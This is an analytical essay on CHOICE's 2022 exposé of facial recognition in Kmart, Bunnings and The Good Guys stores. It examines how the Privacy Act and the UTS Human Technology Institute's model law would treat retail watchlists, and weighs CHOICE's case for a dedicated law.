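# CHOICE's support for the UTS model law on facial recognition

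## Facial recognition in Australian shops and the law in 2022

Facial recognition technology is any system that uses data from human faces to verify who someone is, identify them or infer their characteristics. It became a public controversy in Australia in June 2022, when the consumer group CHOICE revealed that three large retailers were using it in their stores: the discount chain Kmart, the hardware chain Bunnings and the appliance seller The Good Guys. That September, the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) published a model law for the technology, and CHOICE endorsed it. The model law outlines what a statute should contain, but nobody has yet drafted it as a bill.

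CHOICE tests products and campaigns on behalf of consumers. It says it has done so for more than 60 years on its members' money, without advertising or sponsorship. Nicholas Davis, Lauren Perry and Edward Santow, all at the institute, set out the model law in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2022). Santow had earlier led a long public consultation on human rights and technology as Australia's Human Rights Commissioner. UTS funded the project. Microsoft, which sells facial recognition products, gave money to a UTS program on responsible technology. Eleven outside experts advised the authors, who did not ask them to endorse the result.

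CHOICE knew the proposal before it came out. Davis and colleagues list CHOICE's investigation of the retailers among the main influences on their approach, and they thank Kate Bower, CHOICE's consumer data advocate, for her input. They also thank Angelene Falk, who then headed the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the federal privacy regulator.

### Verification, identification and analysis

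The term covers three different functions. Facial verification, or one-to-one matching, checks whether a person is who they claim to be. A phone does this when it unlocks for its owner, and an airport eGate does it by comparing a traveller's face with the photograph on record for their passport.

Facial identification, or one-to-many matching, searches a whole database to find out who a person is, without starting from a claimed identity. Photo apps use it to sort a family's pictures by who appears in them. Police use it to compare an unknown suspect's face with driver licence photos.

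Facial analysis infers things about a person, such as age, health or emotion, and may do so without identifying anyone. Some software that monitors students during online exams uses it. Davis and colleagues call facial analysis highly controversial and say many forms of it are unproven. They note that exam software has wrongly flagged people with disability as suspicious because of how they move.

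Face detection and ordinary CCTV fall outside all of this because neither compares a face with stored faces or draws conclusions about the person. Face detection only establishes that there is a face in the picture. Cameras use it to focus, and Instagram uses it for filters that add dog ears. Ordinary CCTV records footage, and somebody has to watch it to recognise the person in it.

### How a shop's system works

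A shop that wants to spot known offenders needs facial identification, which starts with a watchlist of stored faces for the system to recognise. According to the law firm Gadens, Bunnings' watchlist included people who had been violent or threatening, people who had stolen in organised groups or committed serious theft, and people whom staff had banned. Suspicion was enough for some of these categories. Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, says the list had a few hundred people on it.

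Cameras filmed customers as they entered the store, and software split the footage into still images and looked for faces in them. For each face, the software measured a series of points to produce a biometric template, which is a numerical representation of the face, and compared it with the templates on the watchlist. A match sent an alert to a small group of staff. If there was no match, the system deleted the customer's data within an average of 4.17 milliseconds, according to the law firm Mallesons. The comparison took place in the working memory of a server in the store.

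Kmart's version kept much more. It was meant to catch refund fraud, in which someone asks for money back on an item they never bought. Carly Kind, the Privacy Commissioner at the OAIC, later described how it worked in *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)* (2025). The system took five or six images of every person at the entrance, picked the best one and made a template from it in a second or two. It did the same for anyone who went to the returns counter, then compared the face at the counter with two databases. One held the faces of everyone who had entered that store or visited its returns counter, for a period redacted in the published decision. The other was a watchlist of suspected refund fraudsters that the Kmart stores in the trial shared.

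A match in the first database let staff pull up footage of the customer walking in. They did this if the customer wanted a refund and something seemed wrong, such as a missing receipt. A match with the watchlist notified the employee at the counter. Staff could refuse the refund and could add a new face to the watchlist on the spot, so a person could end up on a list used in other stores because an employee in one store suspected them.

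Although the two systems differed, both processed every customer, because a system has to make a template of a face before it can tell whether that face is on a watchlist. A shop can keep only the faces of offenders, as Bunnings promised to do, but it cannot run this kind of system without processing everyone else's. Much of the later legal argument concerns this need to process every customer.

### What CHOICE found

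CHOICE began its investigation in April 2022. It asked 25 leading retailers whether they used facial recognition, read their privacy policies and sent staff to look at some of the stores. It published the results on 15 June in *Kmart, Bunnings and The Good Guys using facial recognition technology in stores* (2022). Of these three retailers, only Bunnings had answered CHOICE's questions. CHOICE identified Kmart and The Good Guys from their privacy policies.

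That method could miss a retailer that neither replied nor mentioned the technology in its policy, and CHOICE wrote cautiously that these three "appear to be" the only ones. CHOICE contacted all 25 again in July. Its *Woolworths, Coles, Aldi* (2022) reported that 17 retailers, including the big supermarket chains, agreed to a statement that they were not using facial recognition in stores and had no plans to. That leaves five retailers on neither list.

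The Kmart and Bunnings stores that CHOICE visited had signs at their entrances, but Bower called them small and inconspicuous and thought most shoppers would miss them. CHOICE reproduced the signs and policies in its complaint to the regulator, *Kmart, Bunnings and The Good Guys' use of facial recognition technology* (2022). Kmart's notice read, "This store has 24 hour CCTV coverage, which includes facial recognition technology." It gave no reason for the technology, and a customer could easily take it for an ordinary security notice.

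The privacy policies were online, where few customers look before shopping. Bunnings and Kmart, both owned by Wesfarmers, had nearly identical policies. Each listed "images from facial recognition software" among the information the company might collect, and gave the purpose as loss prevention or store safety. The Good Guys' policy gave the company far broader rights. It allowed the company to use cameras to "track an individual through the store", keep the images, and use them to identify the person on later visits. The stated purposes included managing and improving "customer experience".

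All three companies defended themselves after the story was published. Simon McDowell, Bunnings' chief operating officer, called CHOICE's account inaccurate. He said that the technology was used only to keep people safe and prevent unlawful activity, that only specially trained staff could use it, and that Bunnings never enrolled images of children. Kmart described a trial in a small number of stores, aimed at problems such as refund fraud. The Good Guys said it was trying out a new camera system in two stores, solely for loss prevention and safety. Its own policy described broader uses, and CHOICE could not check whether the statement or the policy matched what the cameras did.

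The Lincoln Daily News reported at the time that the three chains had about 800 stores between them. According to figures that have come out since, the technology was used in 28 Kmart stores, two Good Guys stores and 63 Bunnings stores, a little over a tenth of the total.

### The regulator steps in and the retailers pause

CHOICE sent its complaint to the OAIC on 24 June 2022 and asked for a formal investigation. The Good Guys was the first to pause, suspending its trial on 28 June until the regulator could clarify the position. On 12 July the OAIC (2022) announced investigations of Bunnings and Kmart, but made only preliminary inquiries with The Good Guys because it had paused its trial. Kmart switched its system off on 15 July, and later that month Bunnings and Kmart, both owned by Wesfarmers, confirmed publicly that they had stopped using facial recognition for the time being.

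Bunnings and Kmart both defended their use of facial recognition. Mike Schneider, Bunnings' managing director, told The New Daily (2022) about shoppers who had spat at staff, punched them and pulled knives on them. Bunnings bans such people, and Schneider argued that a ban does little good if nobody at the door can recognise the banned person, in a statement that iTnews' *Bunnings, Kmart hit pause on in-store facial recognition* carried in full. He added that the system retained a face only if it was already on the watchlist. Kmart said its use was appropriate and subject to strict controls.

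Bunnings may not have been using facial recognition when it paused the technology. MediaNama (2022), relaying a report in The Guardian, wrote that Bunnings had already turned it off while moving to a new system. A later fact sheet from the regulator, the OAIC's *Bunnings determination*, dates the system's operation from November 2018 to November 2021, so it would have ended months before CHOICE's staff photographed the sign at the door. McDowell had nonetheless described it to CHOICE in the present tense. In July 2022, Bunnings probably gave up only its plan to switch the system back on.

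### The Privacy Act as it stood

Australia had no statute on facial recognition in 2022. The most relevant law was the Privacy Act 1988, which sets out its core rules in the Australian Privacy Principles. The OAIC's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) describes the Act as technology-neutral. The Act neither bans facial recognition nor specifically permits it, so whether a shop can lawfully use it depends on how general rules about personal information apply to a camera and a watchlist.

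The strictest of those rules protect sensitive information, which includes biometric templates and any biometric information that an organisation intends to use for automated verification or identification. Ordinary CCTV footage may well fall outside this category. Kind accepted that a picture of a face is not always sensitive information, but treated the pictures taken at Kmart as sensitive because the system made templates from them.

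An organisation may collect sensitive information only if the person consents and the information is reasonably necessary for the organisation's activities, unless an exception applies. Valid consent must be informed, voluntary, current and specific, and the person must have the capacity to give it. A sign at the door is a weak basis for such consent. In 2021 the Information Commissioner ruled against the convenience chain 7-Eleven, which used face data to learn about customers' experience in its stores. 7-Eleven argued that anyone who objected could stay outside. The Commissioner found that customers had not consented and that collecting face templates was disproportionate to the chain's aim. CHOICE based much of its complaint on this ruling.

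The retailers had a stronger argument under the exceptions. The Act lists several "permitted general situations" in which an organisation may collect sensitive information without consent, and two of them could apply to a shop. One covers serious threats to life, health or safety. The other applies where an organisation has reason to suspect unlawful activity or serious misconduct connected with its business. In both, the organisation must also reasonably believe that it needs to collect the information to deal with the problem. CHOICE argued that citing loss prevention in general terms did not justify scanning everyone who walks in, and that ordinary CCTV would serve the same purpose with less intrusion. The retailers could reply that ordinary CCTV does not identify people to staff as they enter. No ruling had yet settled how these exceptions applied to a shop's watchlist.

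CHOICE and Bunnings also disagreed about whether Bunnings collected any information from ordinary customers. Bunnings said it did not, because it did not keep their images. CHOICE answered that even a momentary capture counts as collection, citing the 7-Eleven ruling, and pointed out that Bunnings' own privacy policy listed facial recognition images as information it may "collect". If Bunnings was right, the consent rule would protect only the few hundred people on its watchlist.

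Besides getting consent, an organisation had to take reasonable steps to tell people that it was collecting their information and why, at or before the time of collection if practicable. It also had to keep a clear and current privacy policy. These duties applied even when an exception removed the need for consent, so a retailer that did not need consent to scan faces could still break the law if its signs were inadequate.

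Many users of the technology had no such obligations because, as Davis and colleagues point out, the Act exempted small businesses, political parties and media organisations. A corner shop using the same cameras and software as Bunnings would generally not have needed to obtain consent or give notice under the Act. Law enforcement bodies were covered by the Act, but they could collect sensitive information without consent where it was reasonably necessary for, or directly related to, their functions.

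In 2021, the Commissioner found that the Australian Federal Police should have carried out a privacy impact assessment, a written study of how a project will affect people's privacy, before officers used Clearview AI. This American service had a database of more than three billion images, many of them taken from social media and other websites. The duty to carry out an assessment applied to federal government agencies planning high-risk projects. The Act placed no equivalent express duty on retailers.

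## What the model law would require of shops and other users

The model law would require almost everyone who makes or uses facial recognition, including shops, to complete a written assessment, and the result would determine which duties apply. It defines a developer as anyone who creates a facial recognition product or markets one for use in Australia, even from overseas, and a deployer as anyone who uses such a product on people. A hardware chain with facial recognition cameras at the door would be a deployer. So would someone sorting family photos by face, although the law would require very little of that person.

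Davis and colleagues rejected a complete ban because it would stop uses with a clear public benefit. In an article republished by the University of Technology Sydney (2022), they add that the moratoriums some places have adopted contain many exceptions and are temporary solutions at best. They chose to regulate each use according to its risk to human rights, so the same software could be lawful in one setting and prohibited in another.

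### Five factors and a presumption

The assessor considers five main factors and rates the vulnerability under each as moderate, significant or extreme. The assessor can add other factors where relevant.

The first factor is place. Streets, supermarkets and other spaces that anyone can enter without showing identification start with a rating of extreme, because people there can reasonably expect to go about their business without constant surveillance. Stadiums, pubs and clubs start at significant. Workplaces, schools, homes and online spaces start at moderate, though the rating for online spaces depends heavily on what the system does there.

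The rating next depends on the system's function. Verification starts at moderate, identification at significant and analysis at extreme. A system that does more than one of these gets the highest of the ratings that apply.

Performance has no starting rating. The assessor has to consider how well the system works in actual use, including staff training, the quality of the stored images and whether errors fall more heavily on some groups. Laboratory scores alone are not enough. Davis and colleagues cite tests of 293 identification algorithms by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which the share of searches that missed a person who was in the database ranged from a few tenths of one per cent to more than half. A shop also has to consider false matches, in which the system matches an innocent customer to somebody on the watchlist. The institute found more of these among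 women and people of colour.

The fourth factor is the system's role in decisions. The rating is at least significant if the system's output materially contributes to a decision that changes someone's legal position or affects them about as seriously. Davis and colleagues think a department store would probably meet this test if it turned someone away because its system had wrongly matched them to a list of banned people, even though the person had no unconditional legal right to enter. Automation is likely to push the rating higher.

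Finally, the assessor asks whether people can freely give or refuse consent in advance. A bank that offers face login as an alternative to a password rates moderate. A supermarket that scans customers for shoplifters and puts up signs at the entrance rates significant, because some customers have no real chance to refuse. Secret scanning in a public street rates extreme.

The model law presumes that the overall risk level follows the worst single rating, so one extreme rating makes a use high risk even if the other four are moderate. If the worst rating is significant, the use is elevated risk, and if all five are moderate, it is base-level. An assessor can rebut this presumption by arguing that the particular circumstances and safeguards justify a lower level.

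### Three uses in a shop

The system that Bunnings plans to introduce in 2027 is a good test case for the model law. According to Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers’ faces across Australia* (2026), it will check everyone who enters against a watchlist of known offenders and delete the data of anyone who isn't on it within two seconds. The table compares this kind of watchlist with two uses that customers could choose or decline. The ratings for place, function and consent follow the model law's starting points, while those for decisions involve more judgment.

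| Factor | Watchlist at a hardware store | Optional face login for an online shop | Optional payment by face at a supermarket till |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Extreme | Moderate | Extreme |
| Function | Significant | Moderate | Moderate or significant |
| Performance | Depends on testing | Depends on testing | Depends on testing |
| Role in decisions | At least significant | Probably moderate | Probably moderate |
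| Consent | Significant, with a sign at the door | Moderate | Moderate |
| Presumed risk level | High | Base-level, if it performs well | High |

The watchlist's location is enough to make it high risk, because the store is open to the public. Better software, clearer signs and faster deletion might improve the other ratings, but a retailer could use such measures only to argue that the presumption should not apply. It might point out that staff check every match, or that the watchlist contains only people who have been violent. Davis and colleagues do not say how strong such an argument would have to be. Santow was more definite, telling CHOICE for *Push for new law to regulate facial recognition technology in Australia* that the law would treat facial recognition in retail stores as high risk and prohibit it unless the regulator granted an exemption.

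The online login is close to an example in the model law, in which a small business lets customers log in and pay with their faces. Customers choose whether to use the feature, it is used only for verification, and they can use a password instead.

Payment by face at a supermarket till is harder to classify. It is verification if the customer first taps a loyalty card, because the system then checks their face against one stored face, and identification if the system searches the faces of everyone who has signed up. Either way, the supermarket is open to the public, so the presumption makes the system high risk, like the watchlist.

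That seems too strict. The customer signed up, walks up to the camera and can pay by card instead. The extreme rating for public places protects people who expect to move around without being tracked, and someone who chooses to identify themselves at a till has temporarily given up that expectation. *Face Recognition* (2024), a framework for judging when uses of the technology are proportionate, links high or unacceptable risk to remote systems, where the people scanned are passive. On that view, what the person is doing matters as well as where they are. The supermarket would have a good case for a lower rating, provided the camera did not also process the faces of people in the queue.

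Taken literally, the presumption would cover someone unlocking their own phone in a supermarket aisle. It clearly needs exceptions, and the effect of the scheme would depend a good deal on how readily the regulator allowed them.

### What each level would require

The assessment, called a Facial Recognition Impact Assessment, has two steps. In the first, the developer or deployer states what the system is for, whom it will affect, how it rates on the factors and what the overall risk level is. They must also declare that they have considered whether any limit on human rights is justified, meaning that the system serves a legitimate aim and its effect on people's rights is reasonable, necessary and proportionate. Davis and colleagues give the example of a school that wants to mark the roll by scanning faces. The school needs to know where its pupils are, but a teacher can call out their names,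 so the scanning could well fail the test.

The second step, managing the risks, covers the system's known weaknesses, including any differences in accuracy between demographic groups, and what the developer or deployer has done about them. The completed assessment goes onto a public online register, and its owner has to update it if a change in the system's design, purpose or setting affects the ratings. Registration does not mean the regulator approves of the system, but it would have made CHOICE's 2022 investigation much easier.

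A business that buys a base-level product can usually rely on the developer's assessment if it follows the conditions of use and registers that it is doing so. Someone using one for private purposes does not have to register.

Base-level uses would also have to comply with the Privacy Act, even where an exemption or exception would normally apply. A corner shop that is currently exempt would have to follow the same rules as a national chain. The federal government agreed in principle to end the exemption for small businesses in September 2023, according to Clayton Utz's *The Australian Government's response to the Privacy Act review*. The model law goes further by also setting aside exceptions. As worded, these would include the permitted general situations, which are retailers' best argument for scanning people without consent.

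Consent would have to be given freely, through a clear affirmative act, by someone who knows what they are agreeing to, so walking past a sign would not count. The deployer would have to tell people about the system at the time and place of use, in a way that lets them opt out, and say where to find the impact assessment.

People who refuse are also entitled to "an alternative without detriment". A shop must offer them another way to enter, or another way to buy the product, on substantially similar terms. It is exempt only if facial recognition is the sole practical way to decide whether to give people access.

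The last base-level duty is to comply with a new technical standard on matters such as data security, image quality, audit logs and accuracy testing. The standard would explain how to meet the law's requirements. It would have legal force but could not add new requirements.

At elevated risk, all of these duties continue and others join them:

- The deployer has to complete its own assessment and can no longer rely on the developer's.
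- Anyone affected by a significant decision must be able to have a human review it, and must be told how.
- Staff who run the system or interpret its results need effective training.
- The deployer owes a duty of care to the people it scans, who can take action if it breaches that duty.
- If the regulator or a court asks, the deployer has to report on the system's performance, security breaches, requests to correct data and departures from its normal procedures.

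The review and the duty of care would probably matter most to a customer whom a shop has wrongly turned away. The duty of care would let the customer seek a remedy for careless use of the system as well as for mishandled data.

### The ban on high-risk uses

The model law prohibits high-risk uses, with three exceptions, including one for law enforcement and national security agencies and one for academic research. The research must take place within a regulated research body such as a university, an ethics committee must approve any use on people, and the system must not make decisions that seriously affect them.

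The remaining exception lets the regulator authorise a high-risk use that is justified under international human rights law. The applicant must show it can manage the risks, and the regulator can attach binding conditions and charge for the cost of considering the application. Davis and colleagues give the example of a phone app that tells a blind person what emotions the people around them are showing, as do Farthing, Perry and Santow (2023) in *Submission to the Privacy Act Review Report consultation*.

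Police and security agencies would have separate rules. The regulator would have to approve their assessments before they used a system, and they could use high-risk systems only to investigate serious crimes, identify the dead or, in limited cases, find missing people. A second officer, usually more senior, would check each identification before anyone acted on it. Police could not use facial recognition to identify whistleblowers or journalists' sources. In *Australia needs dedicated facial recognition technology law*, the Human Rights Law Centre described this limit as protecting press freedom. Police would also need a "face warrant" to scan members of the public who are not suspects, either live or routinely. A judge or similar independent authority would issue the warrant for a specific purpose and a limited time. In *Retailers welcome WA’s facial recognition tech trail*, Kelly (2026)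 reported in June 2026 on a live facial recognition trial in public places in Western Australia, the kind of operation that would need a face warrant.

Davis and colleagues write that shops cannot use the police exception, even to stop crime, and give the example of companies that want to prevent losses in their stores. They add that such companies may try the other exceptions, including authorisation by the regulator.

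### Could the regulator authorise a watchlist?

Even if the regulator authorised a retailer's high-risk use, the consent rules would be an obstacle. The duties are cumulative, so the retailer would still have to meet the base-level requirements, including the right to opt out, and people on a watchlist would opt out. The store also could not scan people first and ask afterwards, because the scan itself needs consent.

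The retailer could argue that facial recognition is the only practical way to spot banned people among its customers. If the regulator agreed, the shop would not have to offer a way to enter without being scanned. But this exception applies only to the duty to provide an alternative, not to the separate requirement for consent. A shopper who must either be scanned or go elsewhere may not have consented freely.

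Davis and colleagues allow for rare circumstances in which neither consent nor notice is necessary. They give law enforcement and national security as examples, where asking permission could ruin an investigation, but do not say whether a shop could ever qualify. They also say that when requirements at different levels conflict, the one from the higher level applies. They describe the terms of an authorisation as extra restrictions on the user, so a retailer would have a weak argument that those terms override the consent rule.

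A store could give customers a real choice by having two entrances, but banned people could then avoid the cameras. One entrance would have the cameras, with a clear explanation of what they do, and the other would have a guard with photographs of the banned people. Banned people would choose the guard, so the store would again rely on somebody's memory for faces, which is the problem the technology was supposed to solve.

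The model law would also make it unlawful for private owners, as well as councils, to link "public CCTV systems" directly to facial recognition and so create live surveillance. The UTS report gives the example of a council network covering public spaces, but does not define the term clearly enough to show whether it includes a shop's own cameras.

Retailers can apply under the model law, but its consent rules seem to rule out any watchlist that requires scanning everyone at the door. The text leaves open whether the regulator can waive those rules. Anyone drafting a bill would have to settle this, and it may be the most important choice in the law for retailers.

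### Enforcement, and the problem of rating your own risk

A developer or deployer that failed to complete or register a required assessment would face a civil penalty, and the regulator or a court could order it to stop using the system until it had done so. Other breaches could bring civil penalties too, although the model law does not suggest amounts. People whose faces a system had processed, or a group supporting them, could complain to the regulator. The regulator could then make a binding decision, which either side could challenge in court for errors of law.

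Davis and colleagues regard the OAIC as the most obvious regulator, and most of the businesses, technology firms and civil society groups they consulted agreed. The Australian Human Rights Commission is another possibility. The regulator would need more money, because it would also have to advise users, help write the technical standard and run the register.

An obvious objection is that the people who want to use a system get to rate its risk. A retailer has a strong incentive to choose elevated over high, since a high rating means a ban. It might also choose the lower rating in good faith, and Kmart may well have believed its own defence of its trial in 2022. A shop that rated its system as elevated risk could register the assessment and switch on the cameras without waiting for approval, which the police could not do.

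Risk-based rules in general may also misjudge risks or miss ones that depend on the context. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) discusses an Australian interim report that favoured this approach for AI but acknowledged these weaknesses.

The model law limits how far a shop can skew the assessment in its own favour. The law sets the starting ratings, so a hardware store cannot reasonably describe its entrance as a private space. Any argument for a lower level would appear on the public register, where customers, competitors and groups like CHOICE could read it. The regulator could audit the assessment without waiting for a complaint and replace the shop's rating with its own.

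Farthing and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the impact assessments required by European data protection law help organisations to identify risks and plan how to reduce them. This is encouraging, but the research mostly concerns organisations that want to do the job properly, so it is weaker evidence of how assessments would work at a company whose plans depend on a favourable result.

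Compliance would therefore depend heavily on how often the regulator checked. Davis and colleagues expect many assessments and say reviewing them all would be unreasonably expensive. A big retailer's watchlist would probably attract a complaint within days. A small shop that under-rated its system's risk might go unnoticed for much longer, and it would already have scanned customers' faces by the time anyone corrected the rating.

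## CHOICE's argument for a dedicated law

CHOICE endorsed the model law in September 2022, three months after complaining to the regulator about Kmart, Bunnings and The Good Guys. In a CHOICE media release, its consumer data advocate, Kate Bower, called for "a specific, fit-for-purpose law" and said the UTS proposal would make clear to businesses what they could and could not do. CHOICE also asked the public to sign a petition to "rein in facial recognition".

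Davis and colleagues asked the federal Attorney-General, then Mark Dreyfus, to introduce a bill based on the model law and to give the OAIC, or another regulator, the powers and money to enforce it. They also asked him to seek matching laws from the states and territories, which generally regulate their own police and agencies. They proposed a federal taskforce to oversee how government bodies use the technology and to represent Australia in work on international standards. Bower urged the government to take the opportunity.

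CHOICE's release said the model law would classify facial recognition in retail settings as high risk and prohibit it unless the OAIC granted an exemption. But Davis and colleagues never list retail as a high-risk category. A retailer that successfully argued that its use was only elevated risk could start scanning without first asking the regulator for the exemption CHOICE described. "Retail settings" is also too broad, because it includes low-risk uses such as an optional face login for an online shop.

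CHOICE's summary presents a strong default as though it were a fixed rule. But for the cameras CHOICE was campaigning against, the summary matches what the authors intended, and Santow had described the law to CHOICE in much the same terms.

CHOICE's statements rest on four claims: facial recognition in shops harms customers, existing law is unclear about the limits on its use, only rules written for the technology will fix this, and the model law contains the right rules. CHOICE never set these out as a formal argument.

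### Harm to shoppers

Bower worried most about mistakes, telling CHOICE that unclear rules made it more likely that "innocent people will be falsely identified" and shut out of services. CHOICE's *Submission to the Attorney-General's Department Privacy Act Review* (2023) also raised data breaches, racial bias and the possibility that companies would use face data to build more valuable profiles of their customers. Jarni Blakkarly, the journalist who wrote CHOICE's 2022 exposé, later said in a statement for CHOICE that people "can't get a new face" after a breach the way they can change an email address.

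CHOICE offered little evidence that these harms had already happened in Australian shops. Neither its release nor the accompanying article identifies a shopper whom a store wrongly turned away. The closest case in the model law authors' article for the University of Technology Sydney is a Black girl whom a roller rink in Detroit wrongly excluded. Davis and colleagues also calculate that if an airport system scans a million travellers in a week, an error rate of 1% produces 10,000 wrong results. A good system with a few hundred faces on its watchlist should have a much lower error rate, but a national chain scans so many people that even a low rate could affect many of them.

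The danger from a breach depends on whose faces the system stores. A hacker who broke into Bunnings' system would mostly have found the watchlist, but Kmart's system also held the faces of ordinary customers, so Blakkarly's warning applies much more strongly to Kmart.

Retailers reply that people also get hurt when shops don't use the technology. The Australian Retail Council, an industry body, counts around 800,000 retail crime incidents in 2024, Kelly reports. One in five involved threats, aggression or other serious behaviour, and 10% of offenders were responsible for about 60% of all incidents. If so few people commit most of the crime, recognising them at the door could protect a lot of staff. However, these figures do not show how much crime facial recognition would prevent.

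In February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews decisions by federal officials, accepted Bunnings' safety case but called the intrusion into privacy "significant", according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal’s Bunnings decision*. The Tribunal also relied on features particular to Bunnings, such as the size of its stores and the number of products that could serve as weapons, so the same argument may not work for a clothes shop. The evidence of harm therefore supports checking each retailer's reasons before it scans anyone more than it supports banning the technology from every shop.

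### Is the existing law unclear?

Bower said the law did not make clear what retailers were allowed to do. In 2022 she was right, since no ruling had settled how the Privacy Act's exceptions applied to a shop's watchlist. Santow's complaint was slightly different. He compared Australian privacy law to Swiss cheese, meaning that it had gaps, which even a clear law can have.

The regulator holds that general rules become clearer as it applies them. In *Is there a place for facial recognition in Australian society*, Kind denied that her rulings against Bunnings and Kmart amounted to a ban and stressed that the Privacy Act is technology-neutral. She hoped the Kmart ruling would clarify when a business does not need consent, according to Biometric Update's *Australia’s OAIC rules on Kmart’s use of facial recognition*. The OAIC said the Tribunal's Bunnings decision reiterated the key principles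 of privacy law. Lyn Nicholson, a lawyer at Holding Redlich, told Cyber Daily that the decision gave "important clarification" for shops. Bower herself had told CHOICE in 2022 that a ruling would be a landmark and guide use of the technology.

That guidance arrived more than three and a half years after CHOICE's complaint. Kind and the Tribunal then reached opposite conclusions on whether Bunnings could scan customers without their consent, so even a careful retailer could hardly have known the answer in advance. Other shops still cannot be sure that the decision covers them. The OAIC told Information Age that those shops should treat the decision as "a useful case study, rather than a green light".

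The Tribunal's decision also weakens the argument that reform is needed to make the law clearer. Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* warned that, without an appeal, consent could become an "optional constraint", which a business could set aside by describing its scanning as a way to manage risk. Kind did not appeal. If that reading is right, the law is clearer than in 2022 but allows more than CHOICE wanted, so CHOICE now has to argue for stricter limits. Bower began making that argument in 2022, when she said consumers did not want facial recognition in these stores at all.

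### Specific rules or general privacy reform

CHOICE's 2023 submission responded to a federal review of the Privacy Act, and most of it concerns personal information in general. The review proposed requiring businesses to handle information fairly and reasonably, making impact assessments compulsory for activities with high privacy risks, and ending the small business exemption. CHOICE supported these proposals, but also wanted businesses to publish their assessments in a standard format and the OAIC to approve those for the riskiest practices. It also suggested a list of banned practices, including collecting physical biometric data as a condition of providing goods and services.

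These changes would achieve much of what the model law would. A shop that scans everyone at the door arguably makes a face scan a condition of buying anything there, so CHOICE's suggested ban might cover this practice without mentioning facial recognition. The submission is therefore good evidence against the claim that only rules specific to facial recognition can solve the problem.

An advantage of specific rules is that they settle more in advance. Retailers and regulators could argue for years about whether a watchlist is "fair and reasonable", whereas the model law treats scanning people in a public place as high risk from the outset. However, a retailer might respond to a law about faces by recognising people from their voice or the way they walk. Davis and colleagues anticipate this and urge lawmakers to adapt the same principles to other remote biometric technologies.

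Specific rules would not need their own Act either. Davis and colleagues describe three ways to introduce them: a new division of the Privacy Act (which they call the simplest), a wider package of privacy reforms, or a stand-alone bill. The government introduced a stand-alone bill on identity matching in 2019, but it met widespread concern and lapsed. Davis and colleagues consider all three options workable and care most about speed. CHOICE's submission also accepts either adding the model law to the Privacy Act or passing it separately.

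The review came fairly close to this position. According to Davis and colleagues, its February 2023 report referred positively to the model law and endorsed, in principle, a risk assessment approach to facial recognition. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much detail Parliament should write into the law rather than leave to the regulator.

### Would the model law settle the question?

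Bower said a dedicated law would make clear "exactly what is and isn't allowed". The model law would not quite do that for a shop's watchlist. The shop would need the regulator to authorise the system, and the regulator would have to consider whether its effect on people's rights was reasonable, necessary and proportionate. Kind and the Tribunal had to weigh much the same things when they disagreed about Bunnings, and a new statute would not make them any easier to weigh.

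Under the Privacy Act, a retailer can decide for itself that an exception applies, start scanning, and defend its decision if the regulator investigates. Bunnings ran its system from 2018 to 2021, and Kind ruled on it in 2024. Under the model law, a high-risk system would have to stay off until the regulator approved it, unless the retailer justified a lower risk rating. CHOICE has twice asked for laws that hold businesses accountable "as soon as they breach customer privacy", and requiring approval in advance would serve that aim better than clearer wording alone.

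### The case for a ban

Some digital rights groups doubt that any safeguards would be enough. Tom Sulston, head of policy at Digital Rights Watch, told Information Age in December 2026 that facial recognition has "very few" responsible uses and none in public places. He called it unreliable and racist, and warned that employers could use it to monitor staff, including by timing their toilet breaks. John Pane, chair of Electronic Frontiers Australia, said Bunnings' new system treats every customer as a suspect. He also thought the retailer's existing cameras did much the same job, although ordinary cameras cannot alert staff when a banned person walks in.

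Neither man proposed a particular statute in these remarks, but Sulston's view leaves no room for a regulator to authorise a shop's watchlist.

Davis and colleagues want to preserve some uses that a total ban would end, including in medicine and the search for missing people. Doctors can use the technology to help diagnose rare genetic disorders, and police in New Delhi reported identifying almost 3,000 missing children in four days. Davis and colleagues also consider narrower moratoriums too blunt, and object that such moratoriums leave many uses unregulated. San Francisco's, for example, restricts the city's own departments, so it would not affect a hardware store.

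These are weak reasons against a ban that covers only shops. Such a ban would not affect medical diagnosis, and Davis and colleagues concede that a moratorium may help with "a very specific risk". To justify an authorisation route for retailers, they would have to show that some stores could have a good enough reason to scan everyone. The violence at Bunnings may be such a reason, but they do not make that case.

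Bower did not call for a ban. She told ABC News that there should be safeguards, or at least "very, very high" hurdles, where the technology might lead to discrimination or harm, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers pitch model law for facial recognition to Australian government*. Mark Morey, secretary of Unions New South Wales, also did not reject the technology outright, but he feared that employers would use it to watch and punish workers.

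### What the surveys asked

CHOICE's main evidence of public support is a survey of 1,034 households, with quotas for age, gender and location, in which 76% agreed that regulation is "needed to protect consumers from harms caused by facial recognition" in retail settings. The survey ran from 22 March to 7 April 2022, more than two months before CHOICE published its investigation, so coverage of Kmart and Bunnings cannot have inflated the result. The survey also came too early to support Bower's statement that the revelations had "shocked and angered" the community.

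The wording is a bigger problem than the margin of error, which is only about three percentage points for a sample of that size. The statement presupposes that facial recognition causes harm, and people tend to agree with statements that an interviewer puts to them. "Regulation" could also mean anything from larger signs to a complete ban. Many respondents probably knew little about the subject. CHOICE's *Bunnings breached Privacy Act with facial recognition use* (2024) reports that awareness of the technology's use rose from 24% to 53% in less than a year, citing a survey from January 2023.

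In that later survey, 83% agreed that businesses must be required to tell customers about facial recognition before they enter a store. This is a better question, but the Privacy Act already requires businesses to take reasonable steps to notify people, so the answer does not show a need for new law. In addition, 87% were concerned about stores saving and using faceprints insecurely, but that would probably concern almost anyone.

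The Australian Retail Council's polling, which Kelly reported in June 2026, seems at first to conflict with CHOICE's argument. It found that 81% of Australians supported using "suspect matching technology" to identify people who had threatened retail staff with a weapon, and 80% supported using it to identify people who had physically assaulted staff or customers. Kelly does not give the sample size or the full wording of the questions.

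These are the most sympathetic cases a retailer could choose. Bunnings' watchlist also included people who had committed serious theft, and Kmart's was for people suspected of refund fraud. The council's questions, as Kelly describes them, are about the offenders a system looks for and leave out everyone else whose face it has to scan. The phrase "suspect matching" also leaves them out.

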